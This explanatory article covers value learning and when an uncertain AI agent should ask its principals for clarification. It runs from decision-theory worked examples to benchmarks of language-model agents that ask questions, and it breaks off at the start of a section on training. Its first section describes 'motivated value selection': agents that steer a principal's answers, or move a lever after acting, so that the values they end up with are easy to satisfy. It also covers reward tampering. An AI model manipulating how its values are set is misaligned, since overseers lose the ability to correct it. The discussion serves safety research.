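# Asking for clarification of values: when an uncertain AI agent should ask, and whether asking removes its incentive to manipulate what it learns

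## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure of its values and to ask about them?

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that studies machines whose designers leave the goal partly open. Such a machine has to learn what to pursue by watching people or asking them. The goal is left open because people are poor at stating their values exactly, and a machine acts on the goal as programmed, however badly it matches what its makers had in mind. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) introduction to a paper by Nate Soares, describes this problem for machines far more capable than people.

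In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions based on what it has observed. Its principals are the people whose values it should serve and whom it can ask about those values. A clarification is an action in which the agent asks a principal a question about values and gets an answer that changes the probabilities it assigns to different values. Stuart Armstrong gives a simple example in *Reward function learning: the value function*. A household buys a robot that can specialise in cooking or washing. There are two pizzas to cook and a splash of mud to wash off, but when the robot is switched on, nobody has told it which job it should do.

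### Utility, reward and probability

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows which outcome will occur, so it uses expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If a cooked dinner has a utility of 1, no dinner has a utility of 0, and the oven fails one time in ten, then cooking has an expected utility of 0.9.

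Reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score, uses a reward function instead of a utility function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward function as a map from complete histories to numbers, where a history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A utility function scores the world itself rather than this record of the agent's interactions with it, but the difference is small for most of what follows. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, from its history so far.

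Bayesian updating is the standard way of learning from evidence. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between cooking and cleaning, then sees plates on the table. If plates are twice as likely to be there in a household that wants a cook as in one that wants a cleaner, the odds move to two to one in favor of cooking, a probability of two thirds.

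An agent that is unsure of its values assigns probabilities to candidate utility functions as well as to the usual hypotheses about facts. It learns which utility function is correct while it acts.

### The decision rule

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives such an agent the following rule. Given the evidence e, choose the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

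To evaluate an action, the agent scores each possible world w with every candidate utility function u, weights each score by the probability that u is the correct function in that world, and adds the results. It then weights each world's total by how probable that world is given the evidence and the action, and adds these together. The best action is the one with the highest sum.

A simplified version of the robot example illustrates each term. Suppose the robot has time for one job before the family comes home, washing the floor always works, and the oven still fails one time in ten. The two candidate functions are u_cook, which gives 1 to a world with dinner and 0 to any other, and u_wash, which gives 1 to a world with a clean floor and 0 to any other.

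A "world" is a whole course of events, including whether the oven worked, what the owner said and what the robot went on to do. P(w | e, a) is the probability of that course of events once the robot has seen e and does a, so the robot has to forecast its own later choices. A 2012 post on value loading (an older name for value learning), whose content is credited to Daniel Dewey, compares this to chess, where the worth of a move depends on the moves the same player makes afterwards. u(w) is the score, for instance u_cook = 1 where dinner is ready. C(u) is the statement "u is the correct utility function", and P(C(u) | w) is its probability in the world w. If the owner's word settles the matter, P(C(u_cook) | w) is 1 in every world where the owner has said "cook", is 0 in every world where the owner has said "wash", and stays at one half in worlds where the robot never asked.

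Washing straight away has an expected score of 0.5, because the floor is certain to be clean and there is an even chance that the clean floor is what matters. Cooking straight away has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the robot asks first, half the time it will hear "cook" and score 0.9, and half the time it will hear "wash" and score 1, for an average of 0.95. Decision theorists call the difference between 0.95 and 0.5 the value of information. It doesn't include any downside of asking.

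The "given w" in the last term matters because it makes the robot judge each future by the values that would be correct in that future, given everything that happens there, including what the owner says. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has a sandwich to deliver and does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. It can find out for a small penalty. A drone that rated this option by its present values, which are split evenly between the two addresses, would see no reason to find out, because under those values both addresses are equally good.

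Most of the difficulty lies in C(u). *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 post that goes through the same formula, places all the subtlety of value learning in the various P(C(u) | w). The formula doesn't define "correct", and Dewey lists as unsolved whether C(u) states that u is true or that humans believe it is. For Armstrong, the probability only describes how the agent works, and an agent could have any motivational structure, whatever the true morality may be, if there is one. An agent can therefore be certain that a utility function is "correct" even if no principal holds it. The probabilities also never have to reach 0 or 1, and Armstrong counts it as a merit of the rule that an agent may stay morally uncertain after it has gathered all the evidence there is.

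Adding up different utility functions also requires a common scale, which the rule doesn't supply. If dinner counts as 3 in the example and the clean floor stays at 1, cooking without asking now scores 1.35 and washing scores 0.5, although the robot has learned nothing new about the household. *Cake, or death!* assumes the functions are already on a common scale, while Dewey's post lists the summing as an open problem.

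### Learning while acting

In most machine learning, learning a goal and pursuing it are separate steps. Engineers collect people's judgments, fit a reward function to them, and then train a system to maximise that function. The judgments are collected before this training starts, so nothing the system does can alter them.

An agent that learns its values while acting is in a different position, because the human's feedback becomes what Armstrong and colleagues call an optimisation "target". An agent that predicts well enough to plan ahead can also predict what its principal will say. Suppose it is considering the question "Should I do A?" It can work out which values it would hold after a yes and which after a no, and how well it could satisfy each. If it would do better after a yes, it can use the wording of the question, or the choice of whether to ask at all, to raise its score. Armstrong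 uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent's manipulation of the process by which it acquires its values.

He traces the problem to a difference between values and facts. An agent can start learning facts without knowing any, but an agent learning values already has some, and they affect how willing it is to adopt others. Starting it with no values wouldn't help, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* draws the same contrast with the term "chocolate bar". An AI that deals with people will learn the concept well enough to know what they mean when they ask for one. But an AI that is told to make chocolate bars and left to learn the definition has a stake in which definition it ends up with, because some are much easier to satisfy than others.

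Finishing the learning before the agent acts would avoid all this, and may be sensible for narrow tasks, but people discover what they failed to specify by seeing a machine at work. Armstrong and colleagues give this as a strong reason for keeping a person in the loop, since the person can correct the reward function when the agent finds a high-scoring trick that nobody wanted. A robot that had finished learning before it entered the house could not take that correction.

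### Answers that reveal values and answers that set them

How much the agent stands to gain by influencing an answer depends on what the answer does.

Suppose a robot's owner already wanted dinner before the robot arrived. When she says "cook", her answer is evidence of that existing wish. If the robot gets her to say "wash" by asking when she is distracted, she still wants dinner. A robot that understands how it got that answer has learned nothing about what she wants, and it has gained nothing by its own standards.

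Now suppose the robot's program defines the correct job as whatever the owner said last. If she says "wash", then washing is correct, no matter how the robot got her to say it. Her answer now determines the robot's values instead of providing evidence about them, so a robot that would find one job easier has an incentive to get her to name that job.

*Reward function learning: the value function* gives a minimal example of this, a household robot with no owner. Two levers determine which reward function is correct, and the robot can move them. Cooking the two pizzas earns 1 under the cooking reward, washing the mud earns 0.5 under the washing reward, and each turn of activity subtracts 0.05. Until the robot touches a lever, it considers the two reward functions equally likely. Doing both jobs without touching the levers has an expected value of 0.6. The robot's best plan is to cook the pizzas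 and then push the lever to "cook", which makes cooking the correct job after the fact and yields 0.8. Formally, the robot has gone from uncertain to certain about its reward function, but it has learned nothing.

A coin toss can illustrate the distinction in the title of *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper by Armstrong and colleagues. Someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock, where you may look at it later. You give heads a probability of one half and will revise that when you see the coin. If you then find out that you may also turn the coin over, your starting probability and your rule for revising it stay the same, but you can now choose what you will "learn".

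An agent can learn its values from a source it cannot affect or from one it can. The bookkeeping is the same in both cases, so a designer can move from the first to the second without noticing. *Reward function learning: the value function* compares this to replacing a read-only list of what is right with one the agent can also write on, and it puts "ask the programmer" with the writable list. Programmers have views of their own, but an agent can affect what they say. If a rule takes the programmer's words as correct however the agent got them, any influence the agent has on those words also changes its values.

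Asking more questions does not settle which kind of answer an agent is dealing with. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts about the world do not by themselves establish anyone's preferences, so someone has to specify how those facts bear on preferences. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat reward itself as evidence from which the agent learns a utility function. An ordinary reinforcement learner would instead maximise the reward signal, and so have an incentive to tamper with its source. Even with their approach, Everitt and Hutter had to constrain the agent's actions to remove that incentive.

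### Where the idea came from

The proposal goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that agents built to maximise reward will often pursue goals that conflict with people's, because getting reward is not a human goal. He proposed "value learners", which can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's history of interaction.

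The 2012 posts turned this into the rule above and applied it to a small example. In *Cake, or death!* the agent does not know whether it should value cake or death, and it can ask its programmer, without penalty, before it produces either. Armstrong's 2015 paper reuses the case with an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, considers cake and death equally likely to be the right value, and "has the option of asking for clarification on its values". The paper thus treats asking as an action like baking. Related work on assistance games starts from a single goal that the agent and the person share but only the person knows.

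The literature makes two claims about asking. The first is that an agent unsure of its values should want to ask. Armstrong holds that if an agent follows his rule, and its probabilities over values meet a further condition, it will not avoid learning about its values when learning is free. It will seek that knowledge for the ordinary reason that it can then make better decisions. The second claim is that being able to ask removes the motive to manipulate. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey had already noted a version of this in his paper, that an agent with well-behaved probabilities over utility functions cannot deliberately act to make one of them more probable. The reasoning is that an agent that wants to satisfy the correct values has no use for a false answer about them. That seems right in the case of the owner who wanted dinner all along. But the robot at the levers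 has no false answer to avoid, because neither job is correct until it moves a lever.

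## When is asking worth more than acting now?

A question takes up a person's time, and her answer may not change what the agent does. An agent that is unsure of its values therefore has to weigh the value of information against the burden of asking.

Suppose an assistant is clearing out a folder of old files, which it can either delete or archive. If the owner wants them gone, deleting scores +10. If she still needs them, deleting scores −40, because she can't get them back. Archiving scores +6 in either case, since the files are out of her way but still take up space. From what it has seen so far, the assistant is 80% confident that she wants them gone.

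### What an answer is worth

Deleting now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, and archiving has 6, so an assistant that acts at once will archive. If it asks first and the owner always answers truthfully, there is an 80% chance that she says "delete" and it scores 10 by deleting, and a 20% chance that she says "keep" and it scores 6 by archiving. Its expected utility is then 9.2, which is 3.2 more than if it archives without asking, so it should ask if asking lowers utility by less than 3.2.

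Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out this calculation for business decisions in which a manager can pay for a sample before choosing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models, and credit Howard (1966) as well. If b stands for the agent's probabilities before it asks question q, and b_y for its probabilities after hearing answer y, then

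VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) × max_a EU(a | b_y) − max_a EU(a | b)

To value a question, the agent works out how well it could do after hearing each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now. In the procedure of Dong and colleagues, the assistant also subtracts a penalty for asking each question. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

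Subtracting a cost makes sense only if it is measured on the same scale as the outcomes. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that the scale need not be money, and could be patients cured or hours of research. The file assistant needs to know how many of its points a minute of the owner's attention is worth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) lets users set the costs of the effort of reading a question, the effort of answering it and the harm of getting the wrong action.

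Raiffa and Schlaifer also show that perfect information is worth exactly the loss an agent should expect from acting without it. If the assistant archives the files and the owner wanted them gone, it scores 4 points less than the best it could have done. If she needed them, it loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, the same figure as before. No question about what she wants done with the files can be worth more than this, because an answer can't be worth more than knowing for certain what she wants. An agent can calculate this limit first and skip composing questions if even the least burdensome one would lose more points than that.

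At 99% confidence, the assistant would delete without asking, for an expected utility of 9.5. A truthful answer would raise this by only 0.46, to 9.96. If interrupting the owner lowers utility by 1 point, the assistant should ask at 80% confidence but go ahead without asking at 99%.

### Why free answers pay on average

Owners sometimes misread questions or press the wrong button. Suppose this owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever she wants. To use her answer properly, the assistant needs a response model, an estimate of how likely each answer is given what she wants and how the assistant asked the question. The table shows how much each combination of action and answer adds to expected utility at 80% confidence.

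| | She says "delete" | She says "keep" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant deletes | 6.40 | −6.40 | 0 |
| Assistant archives | 4.44 | 1.56 | 6 |

In the top left figure, for instance, there is a 72% chance that she wants the files gone and says so, and a 2% chance that she needs them but says "delete" by mistake, which gives 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4. Without asking, the assistant has to pick one row, and the better row totals 6. If it asks, it can pick the better figure in each column, which gives 6.4 + 1.56 = 7.96, so the unreliable answer is worth 7.96 − 6 = 1.96.

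This comparison is also the proof of a general theorem. Write W(a, y) for the figure in the row of action a and the column of answer y, with as many of each as you like. Then

Σ_y max_a W(a, y) ≥ max_a Σ_y W(a, y)

The right-hand side is the total of the best row. The best figure in each column is at least as large as that row's figure, so the best figures add up to at least as much. If an agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, a free answer therefore never lowers its expected utility, and raises it unless one action is best whatever the answer is.

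I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967, and the result usually carries his name, but it had forerunners. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990) contains a proof that Ramsey wrote before his death in 1930 and that Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a closely related argument about repeated bets that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, made in 1931. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended the result to agents that never become certain of what they have learned, which would include an assistant that half hears the owner and can't be sure whether she said "delete".

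The theorem is about average outcomes. In the example, asking creates a 2% chance that the owner says "delete" by mistake and loses files she needs. Archiving without asking would never cause that loss. Asking is still better on average, but a designer who cares more about avoiding disasters than about the average might not want the assistant to act on a single answer.

### When a free answer can hurt

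Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" rules out lost time and missed opportunities as well as monetary cost. The proof also depends on several assumptions about the agent and the question, and each can fail.

The agent has to score outcomes the same way before and after the answer. For an agent unsure of its values, this means the answer can shift probability between candidate utility functions but can't change the candidates or their common scale. The answer also has to reveal which candidate is correct rather than make one correct, or the table above would no longer describe the assistant's situation.

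Whether the agent updates by Bayes' rule, and expects to, also matters. Suppose the owner is wrong three times in ten. After hearing "delete", a Bayesian assistant is about 90% confident that she wants the files gone. Deleting beats archiving only above 92%, so it archives whatever she says and still has an expected value of 6. An assistant that uses face-value updating, adopting whatever values the answer states, deletes whenever she says "delete" and has an expected value of only 5.48, which is worse than not asking. Ahmed and Salow cite a 1989 analysis by Geanakoplos that lists taking a signal at face value among the errors that break Good's theorem, along with forgetfulness and wishful thinking.

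Asking also must not change how good the options are. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can find out for free who the villain is before she chooses. Knowing this would spoil the novel, whoever the villain is, so if she finds out, she picks the biography, which she enjoys less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. An assistant planning a surprise party for its owner has the same problem if it asks her which cake she would like, because the question could spoil the surprise.

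Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is a clock with an unmarked face and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, you can only learn from a glance that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three positions are even, so you will think "even" is more likely and pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on an even number. If the hand is on an even number, you will bet on odd instead. You can predict before looking that you would bet on the wrong side, so you should refuse to look. The example works because you can't tell exactly which evidence you received. If you could, you would work out where the hand was. Some philosophers reject this description of the case, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. Designers can at least reduce the problem by offering a fixed list of answers, so that the agent knows which one it got.

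### Confidence, stakes and reliability

The next table shows the value of a truthful answer at different levels of confidence. The last column gives the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

| Confidence that she wants deletion | Best action without asking | Value of acting now | Value of asking first | Value of the answer | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
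| 20% | archive | 6 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 50% | archive | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 80% | archive | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| 92% | either | 6 | 9.68 | 3.68 | 0.40 |
| 99% | delete | 9.5 | 9.96 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The answer is worth most at 92%, where the assistant is indifferent between deleting and archiving. Below 92%, the assistant would archive if it couldn't ask, and it asks because it might get permission to delete. Above 92%, it would delete if it couldn't ask, and it asks because deleting might be a mistake.

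These figures are reliable only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. Suppose it believes it is 99% likely to be right when the true probability is 80%. It will value an answer at 0.46, less than the 1 point it loses by asking, so it will delete the files without asking. Its true expected utility is then 0, whereas asking would have given it 8.2. Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that the decision whether to gather any evidence can depend critically on the starting probabilities, because no data has come in yet to correct them.

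If every score in the example were ten times larger, the answer would be worth 32 at 80% confidence, while the penalty for taking the owner's time would stay the same. So an agent should ask more readily when more is at stake. The effect of raising only the penalty for an irreversible mistake depends on how confident the assistant already is and how reliable the owner's answer is. If wrongly deleting the files scored −400, a truthful answer at 99% confidence would be worth 3.96 instead of 0.46, because the assistant would no longer delete without asking. At 80%, the value would stay at 3.2, because the assistant wasn't going to delete without asking even with the smaller penalty. If the owner was wrong one time in ten, her answer at 80% would be worth nothing, because hearing "delete" would make the assistant only 97% confident, and it would need more than 99% to risk a score of −400.

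When one action is catastrophic and answers are unreliable, the assistant may do best to take a safe action without asking, provided that action is nearly as good. If the assistant could only delete the files or leave them where they were, and leaving them scored 0, a truthful answer at 80% would be worth 8.

### Learning more and choosing better

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is how much the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. Others ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a threshold. Both measures are easier to compute than the value of information, but they can lead an agent to ask the wrong questions.

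The assistant is equally uncertain in the 20% and 80% rows of the table, so a truthful answer provides 0.72 bits of information in both. But the answer is worth four times as much at 80%, because it is four times as likely to change what the assistant does. An answer would remove the most uncertainty at 50%, but it is worth less there than at 92%.

The difference also affects which question to ask. Suppose the owner has a favorite among four possible labels for the archive, all equally likely as far as the assistant knows, and getting it right is worth an extra 0.1. Asking about the label would resolve two bits of uncertainty about her preferences, nearly three times as much as asking whether to delete the files, but it can't be worth more than 0.1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize information gain because it can favor questions with no bearing on the task. Dong and colleagues object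 to confidence thresholds because they ignore the stakes.

Information gain is a reasonable substitute when all mistakes are about equally bad and the agent has to identify the right answer exactly, as in a guessing game, but it is a poor one when one mistake is much worse than the others.

### Acting first and being corrected

The assistant could also archive the files, tell the owner and let her object, rather than ask first or act irreversibly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option in their method. They value an action by its immediate expected reward plus what the agent could gain by acting again after a correction, minus the user's effort to correct it. They compare this with the value of acting after an answer, minus the user's effort to read and answer the question. With simulated users, they found that asking often added nothing when corrections took little effort.

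Suppose that answering a question or correcting a mistake takes 1 point off the result for the owner. If the assistant asks, she always has to answer, so the expected result is 9.2 − 1 = 8.2. If it archives the files first, she only has to correct it when she wanted them deleted, which happens 80% of the time, so the expected result is slightly better, at 9.2 − 0.8 = 8.4.

Archiving first loses its advantage if she may not notice. If she sees the assistant's message only half the time, archiving first is worth 7.2, so the assistant should ask. Deleting first is even worse because no correction will bring the files back. An agent that relies on correction therefore needs an action it can undo and a person who is paying attention, and it shouldn't treat silence as approval.

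### Asking later and asking together

An agent can also start work and ask when it knows more. It may find the answers to some questions along the way. For example, the assistant may open the folder and find a note that says "safe to delete after March". But waiting can waste effort, because the agent may already have done work that depended on the answer.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the value of a late answer. Learning the missing information at time t is worth at most its value at the start multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to t that depended on that information. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, so a late answer keeps more of its value if the agent has archived something, which can be undone, than if it has deleted it.

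Gulati and colleagues gave language-model agents tasks with one piece of information missing, then supplied it partway through. On a set of short tool-using tasks, when the missing piece was the goal, agents that never received it solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Agents solved 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, though about a quarter of the gain remained at three tenths. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway.

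Agents that received data nine tenths of the way through a task succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% when they never received it. Good's theorem rules out such a loss for an ideal Bayesian agent, which could always ignore a late answer. These agents may have damaged finished work by trying to fit the new information in. However, each kind of information was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so part of the drop could be chance.

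Asking several questions at once reduces interruptions. Raiffa and Schlaifer include a "stage cost" for each round of sampling, however large the sample. For a person, the equivalent is having to stop what she is doing. Suppose an interruption takes 3 points from the owner and each question takes another 0.5, and the assistant has five folders like the one in the example. Asking about one folder would gain 3.2 points and lose 3.5, so an assistant that considers the folders separately never asks. Asking about all five together would gain 16 points and lose 5.5.

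Two questions can also be valuable together even if neither has any value alone. Suppose the owner wants the files deleted only if the project is over and she has a copy elsewhere, and the assistant thinks these conditions are independent and each about 89% likely. Deletion is then 80% likely to be right. A "yes" to one question would raise that to 89%, still below the 92% the assistant needs to act, so asking only one question would not change what it does. The two answers together are worth 3.2. An assistant that considers one question at a time and stops when none is worth asking on its own, as in the procedure of Dong and colleagues, would ask neither.

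### The cost of asking too much

Dong and colleagues warn that too many questions frustrate users and defeat the purpose of having an assistant. The harm from an interruption also depends on its timing. Gulati and colleagues cite two studies of people at work. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed one.

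Tired people may also answer carelessly, which makes every answer less useful. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident about one folder and 99% confident about each of nine others. If it asks only about the uncertain one and the owner answers truthfully, it gains 3.2. If it asks about all ten, and so many questions tire her enough that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the answer about the uncertain folder is worth 1.96 and the other nine are worth about 0.02 each. The total gain is about 2.1, before subtracting anything for her time. Subtracting a fixed amount per question doesn't capture this loss, because each question makes the answers to the others less reliable.

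## Do language-model agents ask when they should?

The file assistant in the last section had two possible wishes to consider, a short list of actions, and a score for every outcome. An agent built on a language model starts with a written request and some tools, and it usually isn't designed to calculate the value of asking a question. Whether it asks depends on whatever behavior its training produced.

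### What agents do without special help

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions to see how often agents ask of their own accord. They gave three models from late 2025 office tasks in a simulated company, each with a piece of information removed, and a tool for questioning a simulated user who could supply it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task, and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through.

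Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". The label doesn't fit their design well, because every task lacked something, although some of the gaps were harmless. Asking more often was not associated with better performance. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, but the models differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of their questions.

They also conclude that no model asks at the right time. Information about the goal had lost most of its value three tenths of the way through, and the models that asked did so later than that on average. That pattern comes from the short tool-using tasks described in the last section. On the office tasks, agents that learned the goal one tenth of the way through solved 11% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 12% for agents that never learned it. Even with a complete request at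 the start, agents solved only 20%. On a third set of tasks, repairing code, late information still helped a lot. Agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through solved 71%, compared with 46% without it. These coding results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. It is still sensible to ask about the goal early, but an agent that hasn't done so shouldn't conclude that it is too late to ask.

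Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models tended to ask for clarification less often when they reasoned for longer. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort, using ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers think the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer. If so, much of it is wasted on ambiguous questions, because an agent can't work out which of two films a user had in mind just by thinking harder.

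### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) to make the calculation explicit. The method needs no training, and at each turn it prompts a language model to play several roles in sequence.

One question in their tests, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. REVOIR has the model propose up to five things the user might mean. The model then rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR rescales the ratings to sum to one so they can serve as probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer these ratings to the probabilities a language model assigns to text, which vary with irrelevant features such as typos and length.

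Next, REVOIR drafts an answer and has the model score it against each possible meaning. The weighted average of these scores is the value of answering now. REVOIR then generates five candidate questions and, for each, simulates what the user would say under each possible meaning. After each simulated reply, it updates its weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average of the results is the question's value. Finally, REVOIR subtracts a penalty for the user's effort. There is no penalty for messages within a word limit that the user sets. Beyond that, the penalty rises with length, reaching one point at twice the limit.

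Suppose the user could mean only the two films, with weights of 0.6 for the 1947 film and 0.4 for the remake, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn", who was in the 1947 film, has a value of 0.6. If having the user answer a question takes 0.1 off the score, asking "Which version?" has a value of 0.9, so REVOIR asks.

The decision changes if the user can object to a wrong answer. REVOIR then adds the value of trying again after a correction, multiplied by the chance that a correction is needed. It estimates that chance as one minus the largest weight. If a correction also reduces the value by 0.1, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and REVOIR answers without asking. Archiving the files first, in the last section, had the same advantage, because a mistake could still be corrected.

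REVOIR assumes that it will act right after the next answer, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together, such as the two questions in the last section about the finished project and the spare copy.

### What REVOIR gains

The Santa question comes from CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous queries, each with a list of its possible meanings. In the tests, GPT-4o-mini simulates a user who has one of these meanings in mind, and a language-model judge scores the agent's final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The "information gain" agent is REVOIR with information gain instead of the value of information, and the "uncertainty threshold" agent keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a set threshold.

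| Agent | Questions, if its answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR, short word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, long word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
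| Shown the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

For this model, REVOIR's main benefit is that it interrupts the user less. With the short word limit, it scores about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions, and it makes fewer than half as many interruptions when the user can object. With the long limit, allowing corrections cut its questions from 5.57 to 2.58, but added 1.27 corrections. The other agents in the table interrupted the user more when corrections were possible, even though corrections should make questions less necessary. On two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave clearly better answers than ReAct when the answer was final.

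When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. Its answer to the Santa question listed four versions with an actor for each, so it covered whatever the user meant, and the judge did not mark answers down for length. An assistant can cover every meaning instead of asking when it is writing a paragraph of text, but not when it must either delete a folder or keep it.

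The simulated user is also stricter than a person would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked volunteers from their university to read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulator had rejected the answer. Real users would probably object less often. However, the volunteers should have rejected some of those answers too, since six of the ten that only the simulator rejected conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a simulated user who responds to one question in five with a brush-off such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR kept its lead when its answer was final, though it does not account for such replies.

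The second test, ADAPT, comes closer to people's values. An agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects for a user who has a hidden list of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of these preferences the agent satisfies. REVOIR scored 58.8% for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask good questions scored 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored around six points higher than an agent that asked at every opportunity, so part of its advantage must come from how it uses the answers.

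Some of the gain came from the example profiles in REVOIR's prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, still better than the fine-tuned model and about equal to asking every time, with one eleventh of the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005 on a scale where a perfect score is 1, so REVOIR had almost no reason to limit its questions. It stopped asking when it predicted that more answers would hardly improve the meal.

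### When the estimates are wrong

Dong and colleagues had published a simpler version of the same idea in January 2026. Their agent chooses from preset questions with a fixed list of answers, and prompts the language model directly for its probabilities before and after each possible reply. It doesn't account for corrections.

They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals. A medical version replaced the animals with 15 diseases and gave the agent transcripts of patients talking to doctors. In a flight task, the agent saw five of a traveler's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. In a shopping task, the researchers deleted details from a request, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". The comparison agents either never asked,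 asked a fixed number of questions, followed a prompt to ask if unsure, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the rivals separately for each condition. It also responded to the stakes. Correctly diagnosing a disease was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, and with the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

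The two failures occurred with Gemini on the animal and disease games combined, at the higher penalties per question. At a penalty of 0.05, the agent scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best rival. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 and the best rival 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when it could have scored 0 by never asking. An agent with accurate forecasts would do no worse on average than one that never asks, because it could also choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Overestimates do little harm when the penalty is small, but they do more when each question is a real burden on the user.

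### Training a model to ask

Methods like REVOIR call a language model many times for each decision. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions.

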